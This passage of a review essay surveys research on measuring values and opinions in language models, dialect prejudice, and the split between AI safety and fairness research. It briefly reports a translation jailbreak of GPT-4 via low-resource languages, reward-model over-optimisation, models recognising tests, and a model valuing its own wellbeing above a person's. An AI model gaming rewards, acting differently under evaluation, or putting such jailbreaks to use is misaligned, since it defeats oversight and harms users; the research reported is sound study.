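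Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries in June 2023. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, and its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked how someone from a given country would respond, the model gave answers closer to that country's, but it sometimes overshot badly. About 31 per cent of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 per cent of the time by default and 73.9 per cent of the time when asked to answer as a Russian.

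Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. This fits Arora and colleagues' earlier finding, from a much older kind of model, that using a country's language isn't enough to elicit its values.

| Study | Models | Questions | Human comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | mBERT, XLM, XLM-R | 24 from Hofstede, 238 from the World Values Survey | 13 countries | Rank correlation |
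| Santurkar and colleagues | Nine from OpenAI and AI21 Labs | 1,498 from US polls | US public and 60 groups | Wasserstein distance |
| Durmus and colleagues | One from Anthropic | 2,556 from international polls | National averages | Jensen–Shannon distance |

Santurkar and colleagues don't cite the paper by Arora and colleagues, which had been public for a year. They do cite *Dealing with Disagreements*, *Jury Learning* and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study as motivation, so they knew the annotation research better than the cultural research. The two papers share a method and little else, so the later one isn't a rediscovery of the earlier one. We can't infer whether an OpenAI model resembles older Americans from the fact that mBERT doesn't reproduce the differences between Greece and Pakistan.

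### How far apart are two sets of answers?

Suppose a survey asks how much people worry about something, with four possible answers from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone says "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is clearly closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but some measures give both models the same score. One is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the people's. This equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the people's. It is 1 for both models, because all their answers would have to change.

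Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer has to move, so it is 1 step for the first model and 3 steps for the second. Santurkar and colleagues divide this by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, which gives the first model an alignment score of 0.67 and the second a score of 0. They chose this measure because most survey answers are ordered.

Jensen–Shannon distance does not depend on the order of the answers, so it also suits questions whose answers have no natural order. To calculate it, we average the two distributions, measure how far each diverges from that average, and take the square root of the mean divergence. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, people choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.1 per cent of Russians chose it. If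 everybody else chose democracy, the model's distance is about 0.45 from the Americans and 0.78 from the Russians, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can score well on these measures without understanding the question. If people split 70–30 on a question, as our ten raters did, a model that always gives the majority's answer has a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.41 from them. A model that doesn't understand the question and picks each answer half the time has a distance of only 0.17. Wasserstein distance ranks the two models the same way, at 0.3 and 0.2.

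This may have affected the results of Santurkar and colleagues. OpenAI's ada, one of the smallest of the nine models they tested, had the highest alignment score with every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal, and with every income band. It is unlikely that ada understood all these people best. Most models also moved closer to a group when told to answer as its members would, but ada was an exception. A model that often spreads its probability over the answers without understanding the question would produce both results.

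Averaging across people causes a different problem, because a model's errors about different groups can cancel out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates this with the two equal groups described earlier, one split 80–20 and the other 20–80, where the model reverses both splits. The total variation distance in each group is half of |0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|, or 0.6. Over both groups together, people and model both split 50–50, so the distance is 0. The case is hypothetical, but a comparison with national averages, like the one by Durmus and colleagues, couldn't detect a real one. Comparing each group separately could, but only if the survey reached enough people in each group. With 50 respondents, an estimate of an 80–20 split has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, and many surveys reach fewer than 50 people in a narrow group such as widowed Mormons.

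### Before and after alignment training

In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA to test whether alignment training makes models less representative. They compared models trained only to predict text with versions further trained as assistants. For Meta's LLaMA2-13B, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 with the further training. This agreed with what Santurkar and colleagues had found for OpenAI's models a year earlier.

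The distance can rise like this even if the model's favourite answer doesn't change. If training turned a model's 50–50 split between two answers into certainty about the majority's answer, its distance from a public split 70–30 would rise from 0.17 to 0.41. We can't tell from the distance alone whether training gave the model different opinions or only made it more definite. The effect on the three in ten raters who hold the minority view is much the same either way, since the model stops giving their answer. But a developer can make a model less certain by changing how it samples its answers, whereas new opinions would have to be trained out.

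All three results can be right, even though Durmus and colleagues report that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect and the other two studies seem to contradict this. Durmus and colleagues looked at which countries' answers were most similar to the model's, and training could move a model away from every country by about the same amount without changing that ranking.

LLaMA2 is now more than three years old. The newer studies discussed here tested only finished assistants, so they can't isolate what alignment training changed, but they can show whether today's models still lack variety. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models answered on behalf of many countries, and their answers for all of them were very close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model scores well for any country whose people are near the middle, even if it has learned nothing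 about them. The paper therefore adjusts its scores for the tendency towards a global average.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* compared models with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Telling a model which culture to represent improved the match. But the simulated people resembled some subgroups much more than others, and they still varied less than the real people, a problem researchers first measured in earlier models.

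The evidence for a Western lean is now more mixed. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, avoided survey scales and compared what residents of nine countries named as important in their culture with what models mentioned when describing it. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match got worse as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend. All three made nearly the same mistakes, with correlations above 0.97. (The residents' answers depend on wording too. The question asked about "cultural artifacts", which may be one reason why 45 per cent of the labels fell under architecture.)

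In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of countries on matters of taste, such as which has better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. An earlier audit by Kerche and co-authors had found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the richer countries of the Global North, but Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recent models from Mistral and Qwen tended to favour the Global South. So not every model is pro-Western on every measure. This doesn't refute the survey results, because a model can praise Peru's culture and still answer moral questions as an American would.

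### Answers that change with the question

Paul Röttger, who had earlier distinguished asking annotators for their opinions from asking them to apply a rule, led the best-known criticism of these questionnaires, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz that places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one. The test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

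Most researchers who gave models the Political Compass Test forced them to choose one of its four answers. When Röttger and colleagues didn't force a choice, models gave substantively different answers. Answers also varied with how the prompt forced a choice, how a statement was worded, and whether models could reply in their own words. Users rarely ask chatbots survey questions, so it's unclear which of these answers, if any, match what users would see.

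Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "an established diagnostic tool" and cites the paper by Röttger and colleagues in support, although that paper argues against the practice. A citation count would not show this disagreement. The 2025 paper defends its choice by citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on several political tests, and it states that its results should be treated only as positions on this test. That is reasonable for comparing models under identical conditions, but the results don't show what a chatbot will say about taxes.

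In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied the same doubts to cultural alignment. Casper and Hadfield-Menell came from alignment research, where they had written about the problems of RLHF and about hidden context. The three tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning, yet the models' answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

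Khan and colleagues also had the models judge job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied the rating scale, whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, whether it had to give reasons, and whether it answered as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. In 13 of 24 tests, the change had a statistically significant effect (p < .01). They describe such changes as trivial, which is fair for the rating scale. But a manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter, so some of the variation could be sensible.

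The results of their steering test need more cautious reading. They asked the models to answer as people from 15 countries would. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the national answers as those were from one another, or 1.94 times when a program had optimised the prompts. But GlobalOpinionQA contains national totals, so the human answers are presumably averages, which are less extreme than the individual answers behind them. If people typically differ from their national average by 0.3 on the same scale, a real person's answers could easily be twice as far from the national averages as those averages are from one another. A ratio of 1.94 might therefore be normal for an individual, though 6.14 would still be bad.

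They also found that alignment on one or two cultural dimensions hardly predicts alignment on the rest. This held for the human data too, so the problem is with summarising any culture by a couple of scores and isn't specific to language models.

### Does a consistent ranking amount to values?

A month before that paper, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had instead reported stable preferences in *Utility Engineering*. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, and they wanted to know whether models have goals of their own, because such goals could affect whether people can keep control of the models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B". They asked each question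 with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the mean of x is 1 higher than the mean of y and both variances are 0.5, x is chosen 84 per cent of the time. When a Thurstonian model predicts a language model's choices well, a single ranking describes those choices.

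The fit was better for larger language models. Circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

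The finding that attracted the most attention was about the value of human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

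Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it ranked the countries unequally, much as before. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time for all pairs of 11 countries. They concluded that the format had created the inequality and that calling it a deeply ingrained bias was unjustified.

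The original design partly addresses this objection. Because Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options, a model that always chose "A" when indifferent would split 50–50, and its fitted utilities would be equal. GPT-4o's utilities weren't equal, so it has some consistent lean when it must choose. But a consistent lean can be very weak. Somebody who doesn't care which of two pens she uses might still pick up the blue one every time, and the formula would treat her as having a strong preference. Whether the lean matters depends on the use, because a program that assigns the last ambulance has to choose, while a chatbot discussing the value of life can stay neutral.

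A separate dispute on a safety forum was about what the question meant. The prompt describes the options as observations about the world, and a critic argued that it didn't make clear that only one of the two groups could be saved. If so, a model might be judging what each piece of news implies about a country rather than the worth of the people in it. The critic reported that the gaps between countries shrank a great deal when the prompt stated that only one group could be saved. Mazeika answered that some of the concerns were unwarranted and came from misunderstanding the paper, though he added that such misunderstandings are usually the authors' fault for not explaining clearly. The exchange ended without agreement. *Utility Engineering* later appeared at NeurIPS, and its abstract still concluded that value systems emerge in language models.

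Trhlik and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on which parts of the finding hold when the context changes. They note that the rankings had already held up when the original researchers translated the questions, reworded them or put unrelated text before them, so they varied the task. Five models made the same kinds of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same. Rankings within a category changed more, and exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of ten to one could therefore become four to one or 25 to one in another context, and a rate of two to one could reverse.

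The formula helps explain why exchange rates are so fragile. If two countries have the same a, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a = 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, and half that difference gives about three to one. The less a model's choices depend on the number of lives, the smaller a becomes, so a slight preference for one country can produce a very large ratio. The evidence supports the ranking of countries much better than it supports the reported ratios.

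Their experiment on countries gave similar results. Changing the task significantly changed the choices in 111 of 300 tests, where chance would produce about 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and the smallest Llama model the least, so greater capability doesn't seem to bring more stability here. Most researchers run their audits with no task, and in that condition all five models leaned further towards the Global North than they did on average across the contexts. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has different stances for different contexts. That may be right, but a model writing a Reddit post may also just be imitating Reddit, without any change in its own stance.

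Consistency is also weaker evidence of values than it seems. A program that always chose the country earlier in the alphabet would never make circular choices, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The results from internal activity and open answers make such a simple explanation less likely for large models, but they don't show what the models would do when a choice had consequences.

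Mazeika and colleagues review earlier work on values in AI without mentioning any of the three survey studies or Röttger and colleagues, whose warning about forced choices had been public for a year. When they find that models cluster on the political left, they credit two other papers from 2024, although Santurkar and colleagues had reported a leftward shift in 2023. They don't present the lean as new, and their main claim, about coherence, goes beyond the earlier work, so this isn't a rediscovery. Khan and colleagues, who are alignment researchers, do cite all five papers, and they applied the NLP criticism to a safety result within weeks of its publication.

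### From answers to behaviour

Survey answers are good evidence of how a model responds to surveys, which developers can use to compare versions of it. If two versions get the same questions in the same format, a developer can see whether an update moved the model's answers away from those of older people or towards those of one party. Repeating the questions in other formats shows how much of the difference to trust. A survey can also reveal that a model never gives an answer that a third of the population would choose. Santurkar and colleagues recommended using their dataset this way, as a probe, and warned developers not to treat it as a target.

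Researchers can't learn what a model will do in a job from survey answers alone; they have to give it the job. The cover-letter experiment was a step in this direction, because hiring decisions affect people even if nobody asks the model about individualism. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) directly tests the link between survey answers and behaviour. It first repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject. So the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found wasn't limited to the models of early 2025.

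The paper then used these rankings in behavioural experiments and found what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap". A model can rank outcomes very consistently and still not work towards the ones it ranks highest. This makes the more alarming readings of the exchange rates less worrying, at least for these seven models. It also weakens the case for checking a model's values with a questionnaire, because good answers may fail to carry over to behaviour just as bad ones do.

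People show a similar gap between their general answers and their priorities in specific situations. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, participants filled in standard values questionnaires and also said which values should come first in concrete situations, such as a family conflict. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. A mismatch between a model's answers and its behavior therefore can't prove that the model has no values, unless we would conclude the same about the participants.

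## What the separation cost, and what it may have gained

To call something a cost of separation, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if these researchers had talked to each other more, which nobody can observe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two fields coexist without engaging, one may reinvent the other's concepts, and both may neglect problems that lie between them. They didn't count cases of either, so their warning rests on argument.

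A convincing case that the separation did harm needs a recorded loss, a usable remedy that another community had already published, and evidence that the people responsible didn't know about the remedy. That evidence is the hardest to find, because a company may know about a problem and decide that fixing it costs too much. The case is stronger if a similar team with better contacts in the other community did better.

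In the table, a cause is "documented" if the record supports all of this. It is "plausible" if the loss is real and a remedy existed, but something else could explain the decision. It is "speculative" if the remedy or its effect is a guess.

| Possible cost | The loss itself | Separation as its cause |
|---|---|---|
| Preference datasets that don't identify raters | Documented | Plausible |
| Dialect prejudice that remains after preference training | Documented | Plausible for late detection, speculative for the prejudice |
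| Safeguards that fail in less-used languages | Documented | Plausible |
| Cultural tests that models may recognise as tests | Plausible | Speculative |
| Training that exploits errors in predictions about dissenters | Speculative | Speculative |
| A safety report without a chapter on bias | Documented for 2026, false for 2025 | Speculative |

No case earns the top grade in the last column.

### Raters whom nobody can identify

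*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, October 2021) urged dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels. It also asked them to share annotators' background details where they could do so responsibly, and to document how they had recruited annotators and assigned the work.

They distinguished four levels of release. For the comment that divided our ten raters, the first level is the label "not offensive", and the second is the 70–30 split. The third gives each answer with an anonymous code for the rater, so a researcher can track one person's answers across comments. The fourth adds what raters disclosed about themselves, such as whether they belong to the group that the word insults.

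Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual annotators' labels with the majority label on eight tasks to show what the first level hides. On the disgust task, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label, as did more than 450 of 1,481 on the sentiment task. Some of these annotators may have been careless, and kappa also tends to be low when a label is rare.

In the sentiment data, White annotators agreed with the majority more than Black annotators did, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. The gap is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The significance test (p = 0.02) is also odd, because its degrees of freedom imply 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The case for publishing anonymous codes is therefore stronger than the case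 for publishing demographic details. Later experiments on predicting individual annotators are consistent with this.

The major preference datasets differ widely in what outsiders can learn about the raters.

| Dataset | Year | What outsiders can see about raters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comparisons of summaries | 2020 | An anonymous code for each person |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons | 2022 | Nothing, because OpenAI didn't release them |
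| Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons | 2022 | Nothing |
| DICES | 2023 | Codes and background details |
| PRISM | 2024 | Codes and background details |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | Codes and background details |

Anthropic released its comparisons about six months after the advice appeared. Outside researchers can't tell whether the same few people kept dissenting, or whether a few raters produced most of the data, though Anthropic may still have that information.

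Many of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed don't report how many raters they used. Suppose raters preferred the blunter reply in 70 per cent of 1,000 comparisons. If 1,000 randomly chosen people made one comparison each, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. If ten people made 100 each, and each always chose the same way, the data contain only ten opinions and the standard error is about 14 points. Readers can't tell which case applies without knowing the number of raters.

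Closer contact might not have helped. NLP researchers worked on the later datasets DICES and PRISM, which suggests that it would have, but those teams set out to study disagreement and would have recorded the raters anyway. OpenAI had also published rater codes in 2020, a year before Prabhakaran and colleagues gave their advice, so at least one laboratory already knew how to publish them. And Prabhakaran and colleagues were complaining about their own field, NLP, which their advice hadn't yet persuaded and where most datasets came with aggregated labels only.

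Rater codes would also leave out the people who wrote the raters' instructions. This matters because, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, project managers and clients often choose which values annotators should prioritise.

### Dialect prejudice after preference training

The most serious cost the separation may have had concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. NLP researchers had warned about the problem early. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed at ACL that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. In 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling the dialect.

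In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues then found a subtler problem. They adapted a sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge the same speaker speaking in two dialects. They gave models a tweet in African American English or a version of it in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. For each adjective, they took the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities after the two versions, and averaged this over many texts. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after one version and 0.01 after the other, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69.

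The five families of models tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the dialect with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since the 1930s. The models also matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, given only a text by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of the dialect 68.7 per cent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 per cent of the time. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the dialect's speakers and 22.8 per cent of standard English speakers.

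Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5 said more positive things about Black people when asked directly, but it did not judge African American English more favorably. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback, but it does show that OpenAI's full training process left the prejudice in place.

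Later tests suggest that the problem outlasted those models. Eve Fleisig and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 understood prompts in non-standard varieties of English better than GPT-3.5 did, and answered more warmly, but stereotyped their speakers more. In 2025, Minh Duc Bui, Hofmann and colleagues found that every model they tested was biased against speakers of German dialects. Unlike in the American study, naming the dialect produced more bias than writing in it. So training that suppresses prejudice against one named group may not suppress it against another.

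More exchange probably would not have prevented this. A DeepMind team had already included the side effects of toxicity reduction in its 2021 survey of language model risks, so at least one leading laboratory knew of the earlier warning before InstructGPT appeared. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote the survey as an example of a safeguard for one concern undermining another. Knowing that filters were biased also didn't show developers how to remove prejudice that a model had absorbed from its training text.

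Ordinary preference training is also poor at finding such a bias. A rater has no reason to object to a reply saying that the writer of a tweet might make a good cook. The pattern appears only when someone compares replies to two versions of the same text. Fairness researchers knew this kind of paired test, and safety teams could have run it on early chatbots, so more contact between the two fields could plausibly have led to earlier detection.

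Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that would require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups equally. Such a benchmark would have missed this prejudice if it identified groups by name. Detecting it would depend more on a specialist's knowledge that dialect can stand in for race than on combining safety and fairness scores.

### What NLP and fairness researchers took up late

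Safety researchers had useful results of their own, including one on what happens when training optimizes too hard against an imperfect reward model. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then searched for replies that the smaller models scored highly. As they searched harder, the large model's scores for these replies rose at first and then fell, because the replies increasingly exploited the smaller models' mistakes.

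When the original model generated many replies and only the best was kept, the large model's score roughly followed d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of a measure of how far the replies have drifted from the original model's, and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10.

This matters for plural values because a company could train a chatbot to please a simulated jury. Models already predict dissenting annotators worse than others, so the chatbot might learn to exploit the jury's errors, especially those about dissenters. The simulated dissenters would then appear satisfied even if real dissenters were not. This is an inference from two separate findings and would need to be tested.

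There is little sign that ignorance of over-optimisation did damage. *Jury Learning* appeared eight months before Gao's paper and used predicted votes to classify comments, not to train a chatbot. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues warned against training on their opinion dataset, which is much the same precaution.

Models that behave differently when tested are a more immediate concern for cultural research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Standard survey questions with four fixed answers are easy to recognise as tests. If a model gives its most careful answers to them, a study may measure only how it behaves in surveys. This may partly explain why Trhlik and colleagues' models leaned differently when they answered bare questions.

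Safety researchers also began studying this problem only recently. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues systematically tested how well models tell evaluations from ordinary use. Cultural researchers who ignored the issue in 2022 had little safety research to draw on, and they had little reason to worry about it with the masked-word models they used.

Researchers in both fields doubted whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Of the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined most closely, about three-quarters of those from each field discussed whether evaluations justify the claims based on them. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. Safety researchers found that a probe meant to detect truth inside a model might instead detect whether a sentence contains a negation.

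The gap between the values people or models state and the values they act on is a poor example of an idea that was taken up late. Social psychologists have studied this gap in people since the 1930s, and NLP critics of political questionnaires raised a version of it in 2024, before the main dispute in safety research about models' "utilities".

A better example is circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a network produce an answer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers hadn't widely adopted it, although some used related methods to study bias. It might help locate what a model infers from dialect, but safety researchers haven't shown that it would fix prejudice against dialects, so it is too early to call its limited adoption a lost opportunity.

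### Did official reports inherit the divide?

Roytburg and Miller argue that the split has spread to policy. They write that landmark safety reports deal mainly with controlling AI and preventing catastrophe, and mostly overlook bias and fairness. Their only citation for this is the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

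The claim is wrong about that edition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a section on bias that covers race, gender, culture, age, disability and political opinion. It attributes part of the problem to training data that over-represents English-speaking and Western cultures, and describes new evidence of bias triggered by a user's dialect. An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), also treated bias as a major risk. Roytburg and Miller's own bibliography lists the 2025 edition's contributors, who include the fairness researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Yejin Choi, who helped write the roadmap to pluralistic alignment.

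Roytburg and Miller's description became more accurate two months after their paper appeared. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has chapters on misuse, reliability, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy, but none on bias. The previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote that they narrowed the scope to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other assessments, including one by a new United Nations panel.

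Isolation is unlikely to explain this choice. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of the divide, was in the 2026 writing group, and Vincent Conitzer, who had urged alignment researchers to use social choice theory, was a senior adviser. Both knew about the other literature. The team divided the labour on purpose, but a policymaker who reads only the 2026 edition will still miss the subject.

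The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, covers discrimination, neglected languages, models that detect when they are being tested, and the loss of human control. The panel includes Hoda Heidari, who works on fairness, Vukosi Marivate, who works on NLP for African languages, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

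Much of the document treats these subjects separately, but one passage connects them. The panel warns that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and that safeguards may not fit local forms of misuse. Its example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Someone who knew only about scams or only about languages could easily miss this risk.

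Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University had demonstrated the weakness in 2023 by translating 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic with an ordinary translation program. When they tried each request in several such languages, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of them for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with about 1 per cent in English. NLP researchers had documented years earlier how unevenly language technology serves the world's languages, so the general warning was available. But hiring raters and testers in hundreds of languages would be expensive, and even a well-informed company might have put English first.

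Roytburg and Miller's other example is UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which they fault for offering few technical solutions and omitting long-term catastrophic risk. It is a statement of principles that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. The omissions could reflect its date and purpose as easily as the isolation of ethics researchers.

### The case for working apart

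Robert Merton, the American sociologist of science, thought that repeated discovery was normal. With Elinor Barber, he studied 264 cases of two or more scientists making the same discovery, 179 of which involved exactly two. He argued that this redundancy is useful because a result that appears several times is more likely to become common knowledge. The theorem about reward models and the Borda count illustrates this. Researchers repeatedly lost track of it, and the 2023 version brought it to the people training chatbots.

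Independent work can also confirm a result. Suppose a kind of experiment finds a real effect 80 per cent of the time and reports a nonexistent one 20 per cent of the time. If we start out thinking the effect is as likely as not, one positive result makes it 80 per cent likely, and a second, independent one makes it 94 per cent likely. If the second team copied the first team's data and method, its result would leave the probability at almost exactly 80 per cent.

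Independent confirmation is of little benefit for a theorem, since a correct proof doesn't need a second one. It would be more useful for experiments, but most of the matched results on plural values turned out to be borrowed. As a result, there has been little independent confirmation and little duplicated work.

Separate groups may also keep working on unpopular questions. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this could work in a 2007 simulation in which scientists choose between two treatments and share their results with their contacts. If every scientist sees all the results, a run of unlucky ones can lead them all to abandon the better treatment. With fewer contacts, they learn more slowly but are more likely to settle on the right answer. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues found in 2017 that this advantage appears only under a narrow range of conditions, mainly when the better option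 is hard to identify. This may well be true of alignment, but we can't infer from the simulation how much separation is enough.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a similar argument without the mathematics, writing that a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry. In their survey, only ethics papers discussed participatory methods with the people a system affects, or fairness for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Only safety papers discussed monitoring a model's written reasoning, and collusion between AI systems came up mostly in safety papers. Reviewers in a merged field might have considered some of these topics marginal.

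Their figures also suggest that crossing between fields may draw effort away from technical work. Among papers that engaged with the other field and integrated its concerns, 47 per cent addressed discrimination or toxicity as a risk, compared with 35 per cent of disengaged papers. But techniques for making systems fairer were less common in all three groups of papers that crossed between fields, at 18 to 25 per cent, than among disengaged papers, at 30 per cent. These differences weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest explanation is that papers about two fields tend to be position papers, whoever writes them.

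Some disagreements are about what to do first, and reading the other side's work wouldn't settle them. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", which holds that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people AI already harms. They also describe a "scoping argument", which holds that demands for justice are too vague for engineers to carry out.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider some of these disagreements legitimate and warn against a false consensus. But they also warn that people who avoid the other side come to believe caricatures of it, such as that all safety researchers put the distant future first or that ethics researchers deny that AI is capable. Keeping the fields separate preserves these misconceptions as well as real differences of aim.

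The two fields may disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. In the 163 papers that crossed between them in some way, a language model recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies. It classed 71 per cent as endorsements, 26 per cent as qualified support and 1.4 per cent as opposition. Nobody checked this coding by hand. The figures probably understate the conflict, because people mostly write about risks they take seriously, but they are still evidence that the fields agree about some things.

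### A joint project

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, is one of the few projects that joined the two traditions and measured the result. Anthropic worked on it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology. They used Constitutional AI, a safety method in which a model revises its replies according to written principles, but let the public suggest the principles.

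About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The software sorted voters into groups with similar voting records, and the researchers favoured rules with support in every group. They measured this support roughly by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose our ten raters split into groups of seven and three. A rule that all seven support and all three oppose scores 1 × 0 = 0. A rule that five of the seven and two of the three support scores 5/7 × 2/3, or about 0.48. An ordinary vote would rank the two rules equally, because seven people support each.

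Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with a model trained on the company's own. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, an NLP test of stereotypes, and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The project combined a safety method, the kind of public participation that fairness researchers recommend, and an NLP benchmark. Huang and colleagues presented it at FAccT.

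The study compared only two sets of principles, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from consulting the public or from the particular wording the public produced. The participants were also all American. A more basic limit is that the voting measure protects a minority from rules it rejects by leaving out whatever the groups can't agree on. If the seven raters and the three couldn't agree on a rule about reclaimed slurs, the constitution would not contain one, and the model would have to decide about the comment without it.
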